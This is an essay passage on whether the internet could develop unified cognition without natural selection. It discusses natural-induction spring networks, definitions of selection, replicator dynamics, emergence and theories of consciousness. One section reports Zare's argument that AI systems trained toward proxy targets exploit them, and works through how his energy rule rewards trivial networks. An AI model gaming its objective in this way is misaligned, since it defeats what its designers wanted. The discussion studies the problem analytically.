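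In a further experiment, perfectly elastic springs, whose natural lengths never changed, represented an outside problem, and much weaker plastic springs did the learning. The plastic springs pulled the masses towards good solutions and eventually exerted no force. Again, eight of ten runs ended more than three standard deviations better than average. The researchers also tested the network on a standard computer science problem, dividing a graph into two parts to cut as many connections as possible. On this problem, eight of ten runs beat the average by more than four standard deviations.

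Buckley and colleagues call this process natural induction, because the network forms something like a general rule from particular cases. They conclude that natural selection is not the only possible source of spontaneous adaptation. This directly answers the challenge that the sceptics took from Dawkins, to name another mechanism and show that it can do the work. (Whether such learning is itself a kind of selection is disputed, and Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues for a definition of selection that doesn't require reproduction.)

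The answer depends on what counts as adaptation. Buckley and colleagues define it as solving a problem better than simple downhill movement can, and improving with experience. Their springs meet that definition. Someone who takes adaptation to mean the kind of organisation found in an eye or a brain will want to see much more than springs settling into an unusually relaxed state.

Watson, Levin and Lewens (2025), in *Evolution by natural induction*, apply the idea to biological evolution, and *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026) uses it to support a theory that cognition exists in degrees across living things. The idea is spreading, but neither paper adds evidence about computer networks.

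### Would internet services meet the conditions?

Both models need disturbances that are frequent enough for the network to visit many resting states but rare enough for it to settle in between. The internet has plenty of outages, traffic surges and software updates, but most are local, whereas each disturbance in the models scrambles every agent or mass at once. Watson and colleagues think smaller disturbances would also work if they led to different resting states. But after a failure, operators usually restore the last configuration that worked, which keeps the network from reaching other resting states.

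Connections also have to change more slowly than states, as they do in much of the internet today. A server's load and prices can change within seconds, while the contracts, cables and software that connect it to its partners last for months or years. Software agents that chose a new supplier for every request would make this less true. Their connections would change as fast as everything else, and the network would learn from whatever state it happened to be in.

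Symmetry is the condition that internet services are least likely to meet. In the simulations, the connection between two agents has the same weight in both directions, so both gain or lose equally from it. Because of this, an agent that switches to raise its own payoff always raises the network's total payoff too, even if it hurts a particular neighbour. The network can still get stuck before it reaches the highest possible total.

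Shared data formats fit this description fairly well, because both servers benefit when they understand each other. Fraud doesn't fit, because a dishonest hotel gains from a listing that drives away the travel site's customers. Free riding doesn't fit either. In the earlier example of agents that check hotels for fraud, each agent does better by not checking, whatever the others do. The only resting state is that nobody checks, so learning has no better state to reinforce. The same is true of Braess's network, where every starting point leads to the same congestion.

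Watson and colleagues point out that in less symmetric systems the best overall arrangement may not be a resting state, in which case selfish changes to connections cannot favour it. They expect learning would still pick out the better of the resting states that do exist. Weber and colleagues cite later studies that made the model work with unequal weights, so exact symmetry isn't essential. But a relationship in which one side profits by cheating the other departs much further from the model than one with moderately unequal benefits.

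Finally, the problem must have a structure from which the network can generalise. The learned connections join pairs, which suits the simulated problems because they all consist of constraints between pairs. Some tasks on the internet also have this form. Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011), in *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, applied the same process to problems equivalent to distributing tasks among agents and to graph colouring, in which connected points must have different colours. Assigning different channels to nearby radio transmitters is a colouring problem, and dividing work among servers is an allocation problem.

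A fraud warning is harder to reduce to pairs. It may be reliable only when a payment failure, an unusual price and a new address occur together, while any two of them alone are harmless. A network that records only how often pairs agree could miss this pattern completely. Buckley and colleagues suggest that such problems require deeper models with hidden states, which are variables inside the network that no outside signal sets directly. They have not yet tested these models.

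The models fit some internet services quite well, especially those that gain from coordinating and have no reason to cheat. They make it plausible that a single network of these services could find better arrangements than any of its members was looking for. Such a network would do more than Bollen and Heylighen's web of nouns, which recorded associations its readers already had.

### Less conflict is not the same as acting for the whole

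The network increases the sum of its agents' payoffs, but that sum can leave out people the agents affect. Suppose hotels that pay for false reviews, the sites that publish them and the companies that advertise beside them all earn more by working together. The network would learn to coordinate them better, and the total would rise while travellers lost money. The network would pass the test of settling conflicts in favour of common ends only if travellers' losses reduced the payoffs of the servers that caused them. Something outside the model, such as a court or a refund rule, would have to ensure that.

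The other difficulty is that the world changes, whereas in the simulations that Watson and Buckley's teams report, the problem stays the same throughout. In the five-server example, after long learning, the connections between the groups have reached their maximum of 1. The original part of each is 0.1, so the learned part is at least 0.9. New customers might then make it better for the two groups to use different formats, changing the original part to −0.1. The split would now be worth 9.2 and the single format only 6.8. But the combined weight would still be at least 0.8, far above one third, so the network would settle on a single format every time, and each settling would strengthen the learned part further. The network could not learn that the split is now better, because it would never visit that state again.

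An organism that behaved like this would not survive long in a changing environment. Some research does suggest networks can learn to cope with new conditions. Watson and colleagues describe simulations by Merav Parter and others in which evolved networks remembered past environments and adapted quickly to similar new ones. But those networks belonged to populations of whole organisms under selection, so the results support the sceptics at least as much as their opponents.

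Forgetting might solve the problem without selection. Suppose the learned part of each connection between the two groups faded by a fixed percentage after every disturbance. At 3%, the learned part would level off at about 0.33, enough for the network always to settle on a single format under the old conditions. When conditions changed, the combined weight would fall to about 0.23. The network would then sometimes split again, and in time it could learn to favor splitting, which would now be the better outcome. At 2%, the learned part would reach 0.5, and the network would keep settling on a single format even after conditions changed. At 5%, it would reach only 0.2, too little to remove the split under the old conditions.

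The right rate of forgetting therefore lies within a narrow range, which depends on how quickly the network learns and how much its environment changes. In animals, selection could have tuned this rate. On the internet, each server adjusts its connections for immediate gain, which does not tune the rate. The operators would have to set it, or the network would need a further process that compares its performance at different rates.

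## Whether optimisation is selection under another name

One biologist might say that the springs in Buckley's simulation adapted without selection, while another might say that the process selected among arrangements. They would agree on everything that happened in the simulation. If sceptics and supporters of the global brain differ only in this way, they disagree about what the word "selection" means.

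### Narrow and broad definitions

*Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) uses John Maynard Smith's strict definition of a "unit of evolution". The definition is close to Lewontin's three conditions, but it also requires a unit to make copies that can make further copies. Fire multiplies but has no inheritance, so it accumulates no adaptations. A sterile worker ant is alive but cannot reproduce, so it is not a unit of evolution. The internet is not a unit of evolution under this definition either.

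George Price, whose equation appeared earlier, wanted a wider concept of selection that would also cover picking some members from an existing set. He told a friend that his equation applied just as well to choosing a radio station by turning a dial.

Donald Campbell, the psychologist who later wrote with Heylighen, proposed "blind variation and selective retention" in 1960. In this process, a system tries things without knowing which will work and keeps only the successes. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, 2026), Campbell thought that every real gain in knowledge follows this pattern, from biological evolution to scientific discovery. The definition doesn't require reproduction, so it includes a person who tries unlabelled keys until one opens the door and then remembers which one worked.

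The broadest definition of selection comes from the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. According to Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Ashby argued in 1962 that any system undergoes selection unless its changes are completely reversible, because it leaves unstable states and ends up in stable ones. By this definition, a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl undergoes selection. Heylighen infers that all systems tend to become better adapted, though with errors and setbacks.

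That inference depends on stable states being good ones. In Braess's network, requests kept switching routes until all of them were slower than before. That congested state is stable, so by Ashby's definition the network selected it.

The sceptics' claim that the internet can't become a mind without selection means different things under different definitions of selection. Under Ashby's definition, the claim is true, but it is no obstacle, because the internet undergoes selection whenever it settles into a stable state. Under Maynard Smith's definition, the claim means that somebody or something would have to copy whole internets for one to become a mind, which is an empirical claim that could be false.

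### One calculation with three meanings

Suppose three servers receive 50%, 30% and 20% of all requests and succeed 60%, 80% and 90% of the time. Each server's new share is its old share times its success rate, divided by the sum of these products so that the new shares add up to 100%.

| Server | Share before | Success rate | Share × success | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 30% | 41.7% |
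| B | 30% | 80% | 24% | 33.3% |
| C | 20% | 90% | 18% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | 72% | 100% |

This calculation could also describe reproduction. The population would contain three types of program in these proportions, and the success rates would be their chances of surviving to copy themselves. If all survivors leave the same number of copies, the last column gives their proportions in the next generation. Biologists call the formula the replicator equation.

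It could also describe Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose an auditor knows that a request succeeded and wants to know which server handled it. Before learning of the success, the auditor put the probability that it was server A at 50%. Success is less likely with A than with the other servers, so the probability falls to 41.7%, even though nothing has happened to the servers themselves.

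A router might instead count each server's successes and divide the next hour's traffic among the servers in proportion. Server A then receives less traffic, but no server reproduces. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) similarly applies the replicator equation to the probabilities with which a single agent chooses its actions.

The match between the first two readings is well known. Iacovacci (2026), in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, credits it to Marc Harper and Cosma Shalizi, who noticed it independently in 2009. But Shalizi warned against concluding that evolution is therefore a form of Bayesian reasoning, because anything that grows in proportion to its size while the total stays fixed has the same form. Harper pointed out in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) that the replicator equation is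 also more general than Bayes' theorem, since it allows a type's fitness to depend on the whole population. For example, if server C fails more often when it is busy, its success rate depends on its share of the traffic, which Bayes' theorem does not account for.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the mathematics of selection to most methods engineers use to train neural networks. He uses the Price equation to divide any change into a push towards better performance, a rescaling of that push, a bias and random noise. He says this is a way of writing down change and "not an empirical hypothesis". The shared mathematics therefore can't show that a router will achieve what evolution achieved.

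### What the formula leaves out

If the router repeats the calculation, traffic moves steadily towards C.

| Rounds | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 72% |
| 1 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 25% | 74.2% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 30.7% | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 12.4% | 87.5% | 88.7% |

Overall success cannot exceed 90% because the formula only moves traffic between existing servers. Iacovacci shows that, without mutation, each gain equals the variance of the success rates, weighted by share, divided by their average. In the first round this is 0.0156 / 0.72, or about 2.2 percentage points. As C takes over, the variance shrinks towards zero and improvement stops.

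Mutation adds a second term for the average effect of the changes, which may be negative. It also ends the match with Bayes' theorem, which only adjusts the probabilities of hypotheses already under consideration. An auditor who considers only servers A, B and C will never conclude that a fourth server handled the request, however much evidence comes in. Fernando and colleagues find the same limit in a model of learning by reward, which selects from a given set of actions and never tests a new one.

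New variants help most when they build on earlier successes. Fernando and colleagues illustrate this with RNA, a chain molecule that can speed up chemical reactions. They cite an estimate that a random pool would need about 10 billion molecules, each 100 units long, for an even chance of containing one that performs a particular simple reaction. They think the true number is at least ten times higher. In simulations with mutation and selection, a population of 10,000 molecules typically reached its target in about 100 generations, or roughly a million molecules in all. That is far fewer, though the comparison is rough because the targets differed.

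Copying helps improvements accumulate because the original survives if a changed copy fails. Iacovacci compares each mutation to an experiment in which the parent is the control. A single internet has no unchanged copy to serve as a control. Engineers can try a new rule in one region and keep the old rule elsewhere, but Iacovacci's comparison assumes that the treated unit doesn't affect the control. Regions of the internet constantly exchange traffic, so a rule that speeds up one region may do so by slowing down another.

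The formula also takes the measure of success as given. Suppose a quarter of C's successes are bookings at fraudulent hotels, while A and B have none. C's real success rate is then 67.5%, which makes B the best server. The router still moves all traffic to C. The measured success rate rises from 72% towards 90%, but the real rate ends at 67.5%, where it began. Somebody has to decide what counts as success in the router reading, whereas in the reproduction reading success simply means leaving more copies.

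### Small directed steps

Gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network, changes a single system. It calculates how a slight change in each setting would affect the system's error, moves every setting a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. There is no population of competing systems, so Maynard Smith's definition excludes it. Campbell's definition also excludes it, because the changes are not blind. Ashby's definition includes both gradient descent and the marble.

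Under some conditions, gradient descent and selection produce the same change. Suppose servers differ in how many minutes they keep a hotel price in memory before requesting a new one, and the variance of these times is 4. Each extra minute adds 0.1 to a server's relative fitness, which is its number of copies divided by the average number. In Frank's version of the Price equation, selection changes the average time by the slope of relative fitness against time, multiplied by the variance, so the average rises by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 minutes. A single server that multiplied the same slope by a step size of 4, as in gradient descent, would also add 0.4 minutes to its time. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a proof by Kucharavy and colleagues that one class of evolutionary algorithms is equivalent in a limiting case to a common form of gradient descent.

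The two processes differ more when a population is spread widely across possible solutions. Such a population can hold several different solutions at once, whereas a single system that accepts only improvements may get stuck on one that is better only than similar solutions. But gradient descent can improve a million settings in one step, while most blind changes to a complicated system make it worse.

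A system can improve a great deal without copying if something measures its error and traces that error back to each setting. In a neural network, the training program does both. On the internet, each operator can measure how a setting affects its own server but can rarely see how it affects everybody else. If every operator adjusted its settings to improve only its own results, the whole network could perform worse, as in Braess's paradox, where a new road can lengthen everyone's trip because each driver picks the fastest route for themselves.

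### The brain as a test

A brain learns without being copied. The biologist Gerald Edelman argued in 1987 that it learns by selection among its parts, a theory he called neural Darwinism. Development first produces many groups of tightly connected neurons, and the neurons within each group mostly fire together. Groups that respond well to a stimulus then gain stronger connections and become more likely to respond again, while others weaken. *Variability of Neuronal Responses* describes a third stage, in which signals passing back and forth between groups tie the brain's current state to its long-term memories.

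Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure and later turned to neuroscience, saw no useful analogy between Edelman's theory and natural selection, but the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the analogy was sound. Fernando and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the two meanings of selection. Edelman's groups fit Price's broad concept because the better ones gain influence, just as server C gains traffic. They are not units of evolution, because no group copies itself. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* defends Edelman on the grounds that his theory needs only a repertoire of options to choose from and "is not itself an evolutionary theory". This defence accepts Crick's point about copying but treats it as irrelevant to the theory.

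Fernando and colleagues think copying matters, because without it a useful pattern of connections in one group of neurons can't spread to another. They suggest that brains might contain patterns that copy themselves, but *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* acknowledged in 2015 that no experiment had confirmed this. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* places Edelman's theory halfway between simple hill-climbing and a full evolutionary search.

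Their criticism applies less to the internet than to the brain, because operators can easily copy a useful routine from one server to others. If brains can manage without copying between their parts, this ability gives the internet an advantage over them.

*Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* (Garson, 2012) uses reading as an example of an ability too new for natural selection over evolutionary time to explain the brain structures behind it. Each child's brain acquires those structures by learning. A system therefore does not have to reproduce as a whole to learn.

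But evolution built the capacity to learn. In the theory of the French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux, which Fernando and colleagues also discuss, genes limit which connections can form, and experience then prunes the surplus. Models of Edelman's theory use dopamine, a chemical signal of reward, to determine which connections grow stronger. A child who learns to read already has the wiring, a way of changing it and a signal of success, all of which selection shaped over many generations. The brain therefore shows that some gains in cognition need no new round of selection, but not that a network could learn as a brain does without something to supply these things.

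### Designers in place of evolution

Engineers already supply that preparation for artificial neural networks by choosing the initial wiring, the rule for changing it and the measure of error. These networks then learn to recognise speech or faces although they have no evolutionary ancestors. The engineers evolved, as a sceptic may point out, but selection acted on their animal ancestors and did not require a population of competing internets.

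The internet is harder to optimise because nobody owns all of it. A laboratory can change every connection in a neural network it trains, whereas an internet operator can change only its own machines and contracts. Standards bodies could still set some common rules, which might require servers to charge the fee that relieved Braess's traffic jam or set the rate at which learned connections fade. These rules involve only modest design, and operators who lost money by them would have reason to ignore them.

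Designers also need to know which rules will work. Evolution worked without this knowledge because it tried so many animals. Engineers can imitate this by building small networks, comparing them and developing the best. In Campbell's sense this is selection of whole networks, although it takes place in a laboratory before anyone changes the real internet. A sceptic could then say that selection was necessary, and a supporter could agree but point out that it didn't require a population of internets. Their remaining disagreement would be mostly about what to call "selection".

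Prototypes can mislead, however. The extra link in Braess's network sped up light traffic and slowed down heavy traffic, so engineers who tested it at half the real load would have recommended it. Natural selection tests animals at full size in the places where they live, but many of them die in the process.

### Selection without a stated goal

Zare argues that training an artificial intelligence (AI) towards a chosen target produces systems that exploit the target, because any target is only a proxy, or stand-in, for what people want. Evolution, he says, created intelligence without a proxy objective. He therefore proposes an "OMEGA Shift", in which researchers create an environment and let intelligence evolve there instead of choosing a target for it.

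Zare's environment is a grid of small neural networks, each starting with between 5 and 50 nodes. The networks predict what comes next in streams of data. They gain energy from good, compact predictions. Computing uses energy, and so does existing. A network that runs out of energy disappears, and one with enough to spare copies itself with random changes. Zare has published the theory but no experiments with it.

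He grants that the energy rule formally serves as a fitness function, but he thinks it works like gravity, not like a teacher grading an exam. The rule doesn't refer to any human intention, so the networks can't exploit a gap between what it measures and what somebody wanted.

The rule itself provides a test of this claim. A network's energy income is proportional to

C = (size of the input / number of active nodes) × e^(−prediction error)

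Suppose each input has 100 values, scaled so that always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of 1. Under the rule, a network that predicts perfectly with ten active nodes scores 100/10 × 1 = 10. A network with one active node that always guesses the average scores 100 × e^(−1), or about 37, which is almost four times as high.

Zare anticipates that tiny networks might benefit in this way and proposes setting the fixed cost of existing higher than a trivial network can earn. With the other constants set to 1, that cost would have to exceed 37, which would eliminate the perfect predictor too. A researcher could repair the rule by adding up the errors over all 100 values instead of averaging them, which would reduce the guesser's score to practically zero. But the rule needs repair only because the researcher wanted intelligent networks and it rewards others. Zare calls the ratio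 of input size to active nodes a "proxy" and discusses several ways networks might game it.

He is right about natural evolution in one respect. Reproduction there isn't a proxy for another goal, so an organism that reproduces without thinking hasn't exploited a flawed measure. But reproduction is a poor proxy for someone who wants cognition. Tierra, which also had no stated goal, mostly rewarded short programs and parasites. Zare accepts that his networks might likewise evolve towards bare survival. He hopes that competition between networks that feed on each other's outputs will make them more complex, and leaves the question to future experiments.

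Revenue on the internet works much like energy in Zare's grid. A server that earns less than it costs usually shuts down without anyone having to grade it. But a server can earn as much by hiding fraud as by catching it.

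## What each side assumes about emergence

Zare hopes that intelligence will arise in his grid of networks without anyone designing it, and people who expect a global brain hope for much the same on the internet. Both could call this intelligence emergent, but philosophers use that word in two very different senses, and neither explains how servers would come to think together.

### Weak and strong emergence

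The standard example of weak emergence is the Game of Life, devised by the British mathematician John Conway. It uses a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. The rules contain nothing about movement, yet one pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Conway proved that streams of gliders can form circuits capable of any computation.

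Another pattern of five cells, the R pentomino, expands irregularly and sends out gliders. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, points out that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to apply the rules step by step. It stops growing after 1,103 steps. He calls a property of a whole system weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions but can be derived only by simulation. This isn't because people are too slow or ignorant to see the answer, since even a vastly faster calculator would have to go through the steps.

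Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks this definition is too broad. The exact position of every packet on the internet at a given moment might be derivable only by simulation, but the positions would have no overall pattern. She therefore also requires that the state of the whole be compressible, meaning that it can be described more briefly than by listing all the parts. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used the same idea when they compressed their soup of programs to detect takeovers.

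Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, uses a looser definition, calling a property weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the parts. Few people would expect a new link in Braess's network to slow every request down, so the delay is weakly emergent by Chalmers's definition. It isn't by Bedau's, because the delay can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic, without a simulation.

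Chalmers calls a property strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in principle, from the facts about the parts. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about brains still couldn't work out what it is like to see red. If he is right, there must be extra laws linking physical states to experiences. Bedau criticises a somewhat different version, in which the whole also has a power over its parts that doesn't come from their interactions. He finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and says that its defenders keep citing the same papers, most of them about 25 years old.

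A claim about unified cognition doesn't depend on either version of strong emergence. Whether a network shares information, learns, settles conflicts and outlasts its parts depends on what those parts do, which could in principle be checked from a complete record of every message and program. Chalmers thinks that the facts of biology and economics follow from the physical facts together with the facts about consciousness. Sceptics therefore can't object that a network with unified cognition would break the known laws of nature, and supporters still have to give a mechanism rather than say that wholes are mysterious. Heylighen doesn't appeal to mystery even for subjective experience, a puzzle he called "merely a badly formulated problem" when Goertzel interviewed him for H+ Magazine in 2011.

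Belief in emergence does not separate supporters from sceptics, because a product of selection, such as a brain, can also be emergent. In *Thoughts on emergence*, from a newsgroup discussion, Chalmers (1990) suggested that a property is emergent if it is interesting and was not among the goals of the design. Evolution has no real goals, but people can describe it as if it did. Intelligence is emergent if the goal is to copy genes or produce organisms that survive, but not if the goal is to produce intelligent organisms. Both descriptions fit the same evolutionary history.

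This definition also covers unwanted effects. One of Chalmers's examples is a computer system that becomes overloaded at about 35 users, a limit no designer chose. By the same standard, internet congestion is as emergent as a global mind would be.

### What the word leaves out

In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argues that people use the noun "emergence" as an explanation when it names no mechanism. He doesn't object to the verb in a claim such as "chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms", because a specific physical model supports it. But in his view, saying only that intelligence is an emergent phenomenon doesn't let anyone make new predictions. He suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether the sentence has lost anything.

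De Rosnay's prediction that a sufficiently linked web would probably become a new form of life does badly on this test because it doesn't describe the steps by which links would produce life. The model by Watson and colleagues does much better because it specifies how each connection changes, and anyone can work out when the network will settle into a worse state.

In a discussion of *Is Emergence Magic?*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky, one reader defended the word "emergent", arguing that it is informative because it rules out central control and conscious design. Another searched the web and soon found an interview in which the writer Steven Johnson called emergence "something magical", so Yudkowsky was criticising a view that someone had expressed. The first reader's defence is fair but limited. Calling a global brain emergent would tell us that no company or government had built it to a plan,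 but selection, learning and luck would all remain possible explanations.

Sceptics can make the same mistake with "selection". Saying only that a brain's coherence must have been selected for explains very little. They can let others check the claim by saying what varied, what passed the variations on and which variants left more copies.

### When do patterns serve the whole?

Supporters of the global brain assume that connection, feedback and mutual adjustment will produce functional organisation, in which the parts do something useful for the whole. Sceptics accept that interaction readily produces patterns, but think that few of these serve the whole and that something has to favour the ones that do.

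The sceptics are right that the number of possible rules grows very quickly. Suppose three yes-or-no signals, such as an unusual price, are enough to identify a fraudulent hotel. The signals have eight possible combinations. A rule specifies whether to give a warning for each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. With five signals there are 32 combinations and about 4.3 billion rules. Interacting servers will end up following some rule, but if only one is right, they are unlikely to find it by chance.

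Feedback greatly improves the odds of finding the right rule. If the same combination of signals always has the same outcome, and the network receives feedback on whether each hotel was honest, it can learn the outcomes of the eight combinations one at a time. Eight well-chosen cases are therefore enough to find the right rule among 256, and 32 are enough for five signals. The supporters' strongest point is that this requires no rival network.

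But information about each hotel has to reach the part of the network that applies the rule, and that part has to change the rule in response. A cheated traveller may complain only to a bank. The site that recommended the hotel may never receive the complaint, or may ignore it to keep its commission. Supporters often assume that this feedback works, when they need to show it. In the H+ Magazine interview, Heylighen said that the global brain must organise itself because it is far too complex for any designer to specify fully. That doesn't follow, since a system can be too complex to design and also badly organised.

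He then described how coordination might spread. One agent's action changes the situation for others, which presents them with a challenge. If they react appropriately, they cooperate, and "in the best case" such patterns spread until the whole collective is coordinated. He admitted that the global brain's coordination was still far from optimal, and hoped the idea of challenge would help, although he did not yet know precisely how. He took a middle position on design, expecting the global brain to arise partly from the activities of "relatively clueless people" and partly through clever engineering.

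The noun experiment and Watson's model support the optimistic assumption where the parts have reason to agree. Nobody has shown that it holds where one part gains by misleading another. In Braess's network and among the parasites in Tierra, local success either harmed the whole or did nothing for it, which is good evidence for the sceptics' assumption. Sceptics go beyond this evidence if they add that only selection among whole systems can favour useful patterns. In simulations by Buckley and colleagues, springs settled into better arrangements without such selection, though the problems were much simpler than recognising fraud.

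### Counting transistors

Slate's *Will the Internet become self-aware?* (2014) repeats the 2012 count that began Koch's argument for a conscious internet. The internet connects several billion computers, each with hundreds of millions of transistors, for a total of about 10¹⁸ transistors. That is about a thousand times the 10¹⁵ or so synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells signal to each other, in a human brain. Koch concluded that the internet could in principle be conscious and that it might already "feel like something" to be the internet.

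Unlike Carroll, he didn't think the internet's lack of natural selection was a reason to doubt that it could become conscious. He thought that a conscious internet might simply lack survival instincts and would at first be "utterly naive to the world".

The number of transistors alone proves little, because there would still be 10¹⁸ of them if everyone unplugged their computers from the network tonight. Koch himself later gave a good counterexample in *Consciousness* (Tononi and Koch, 2014). The cerebellum contains 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion nerve cells, but people who lose nearly all of it have slurred speech and an unsteady walk and report no loss of consciousness.

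The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Science 2.0 quotes from the Slate interviews, agreed with Koch that the internet had the right kind of connectivity to be the physical basis of a planetary mind. But he thought its architecture was so different from a brain's that consciousness was "unlikely in the extreme". Pigliucci asked what established principle showed that the connectivity was right. He also objected that ecosystems are very complex too, which is a good argument against the view that complexity is enough. A supporter can answer that ecosystems have the wrong kind of complexity, but then has to describe the right kind.

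Sejnowski compares structures, which is a better argument than a count. The internet reroutes its packets as conditions change and sends them through hubs, much as the cortex sends signals through intermediate areas. But a hub that forwards a fraud warning to the right address hasn't used the warning to decide anything, and Sejnowski notes that the internet still answers only the questions people think to ask it.

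Pigliucci also doubts that silicon could do what living tissue does. He borrows the philosopher John Searle's example that a perfect computer simulation of photosynthesis produces no sugar. If consciousness likewise depends on the physical material, a network of computers might compute everything a brain does and feel nothing. This objection seems weaker for cognition, because a computer that simulates adding two numbers or choosing a route actually does so.

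### Why causal structure matters

According to integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and Koch favours, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect each other. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) begin with features that they believe every experience has, such as existing for whoever has it and being a single whole with definite limits. They then require a physical counterpart for each feature. For unity, a system's power to affect itself must be more than the separate powers of its parts.

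To measure this, they divide the system in the way that makes the least difference and calculate how much is lost. The result is the system's integrated information, φ. They also add up the corresponding values for all the causal distinctions and relations within the system, and they identify this total, Φ, with the amount of consciousness.

The number of parts in a system doesn't determine whether it is integrated, as two pairs of switches can illustrate. In the first pair, each switch takes the position the other had a moment ago. In the second, each switch keeps its own position. In both pairs, the present positions can be used to predict the next ones. If random noise replaces every signal between the switches, this remains true of the second pair but not the first, so only the first pair is integrated.

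IIT also holds that among overlapping sets of parts, only the most integrated one is conscious. Tononi and Koch predict that if the 200 million fibres between the two halves of a brain gradually became less effective, one mind would at some point suddenly become two. Under the same rule, if a global brain that included people ever became more integrated than the brains inside it, those people would lose their separate experiences. Otherwise, only the individual people would be conscious. Tononi and Koch say that a group of individuals is not conscious.

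A network made only of machines avoids the overlap but has another problem. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) explains that, under IIT, a physical computer would probably break down into many parts instead of forming one causal entity, whatever software it ran. A silicon brain would be conscious under the theory if its causal structure closely matched that of a natural brain. On Koch's own theory, then, the 10¹⁸ transistors in ordinary computers give very little reason to expect a conscious Internet.

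However, IIT can't be used to decide whether the internet has unified cognition, because systems that behave identically can differ in integrated information. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a pair of systems from Tononi and Koch that perform the same function. One has feedback, while the other has more components and passes signals only forwards, so its Φ is zero. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) compares systems with and without feedback that also have the same amount of memory and go through the same sequence of overall states, and questions whether feedback adds anything in such cases. In principle, a network could pass all four tests for unified cognition and still have no experience according to IIT.

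Integration may nevertheless be useful. Tononi and Koch cite simulations in which simple artificial creatures had to cross mazes, and their brains evolved by natural selection over 60,000 generations. The better adapted a creature was, the more integrated information its brain had. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a case in which selection produced a more unified system. But all the creatures came from lineages under selection, so the simulations don't show whether a single network would also become more integrated by learning.

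Tononi and Koch also describe a practical way to look for integration. Researchers send a magnetic pulse through the skull into a person's cortex and record the electrical response. In conscious people the response spreads widely and differs from place to place. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local or spreads in the same simple form everywhere. Engineers could try something similar by taking one server offline. The network would resemble an unconscious brain if only the server's direct clients reacted, or if an identical failure spread to every server. A more integrated network would respond in many places, in ways suited to each. The test would provide evidence about how the network handles information but leave open whether it feels anything.

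### Does a global brain need one workspace?

Psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory explains how a brain with many specialised parts can attend to one thing. According to Veitas and Weinbaum (2014), in *Cognitive Development of the Web*, simple modules process information in parallel and compete for a central stage, the workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning item to all the modules, which devote much of their capacity to it while other items are suppressed. The item's importance soon fades, and the competition starts again. The workspace is a bottleneck because it can broadcast only one item at a time.

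In the H+ Magazine interview, Heylighen saw no particular reason for the global brain to develop such a bottleneck. He said that billions of people and their computers can work on many difficult problems at once. Goertzel replied that the global brain was not yet organised to attack problems far harder than individuals could, and that a future one might create bottlenecks if it tried to. Heylighen agreed that this was worth investigating. Goertzel had already suggested at the Brussels workshop in 2001 that an advanced AI system could serve as an engineered workspace.

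The number of messages each server can handle is a limit too, in addition to total capacity. Suppose each of a million servers sends one message a second to all the others. Every server then receives almost a million messages a second. If it can handle only 100, then only one message in 10,000 can go to everybody, and some mechanism has to select which. Adding servers makes this worse because it increases the number of messages, while each server can still handle only 100 a second.

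Heylighen's answer would be selective broadcasting. He expected a message's reach to depend on its importance. A pandemic would concern everybody, while a revolution in the Middle East would get little attention from farmers in Latin America. This removes most of the traffic, but somebody or something still has to judge importance. Heylighen complained that news media do this with short-term political and economic motives. He hoped the global brain would do better, and suggested ranking messages the way search engines rank websites and news as one possible method. In the same interview, he called the secrecy of commercial ranking systems a major obstacle because it makes self-serving manipulation hard to detect.

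A single workspace may also matter less to the internet than to an animal. An animal's body can't run left and right at once, but the internet can send one traveller to Lisbon and another to Oslo without conflict. It needs a common decision only where actions interfere, such as when two services need the same link or a shared standard. Unity therefore requires some way to resolve these cases, but not a single channel through which everything passes.

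Veitas and Weinbaum replace the single workspace with many temporary ones, which they call coalitions. Several agents notice the same combination of events, form a coalition, choose a joint response and then separate. Each time they do this, they become more likely to do it again. Success strengthens this tendency further, and it fades without use, a kind of forgetting that Watson's network lacked. A coalition that recurs often enough acts as an agent itself and can join larger coalitions.

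Conflicts between coalitions remain the weak point. When two coalitions need the same agent at once, the agent stays with the one to which it is most committed. A hotel-price server that has worked profitably with advertisers for years would keep working with them rather than join a new coalition trying to warn travellers. Here too, strengthening successful coalitions helps travellers only if the travellers' losses count against success. Veitas and Weinbaum present a conceptual framework but no experiment showing whether such coalitions form or what they would do.

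### Measuring what the parts do together

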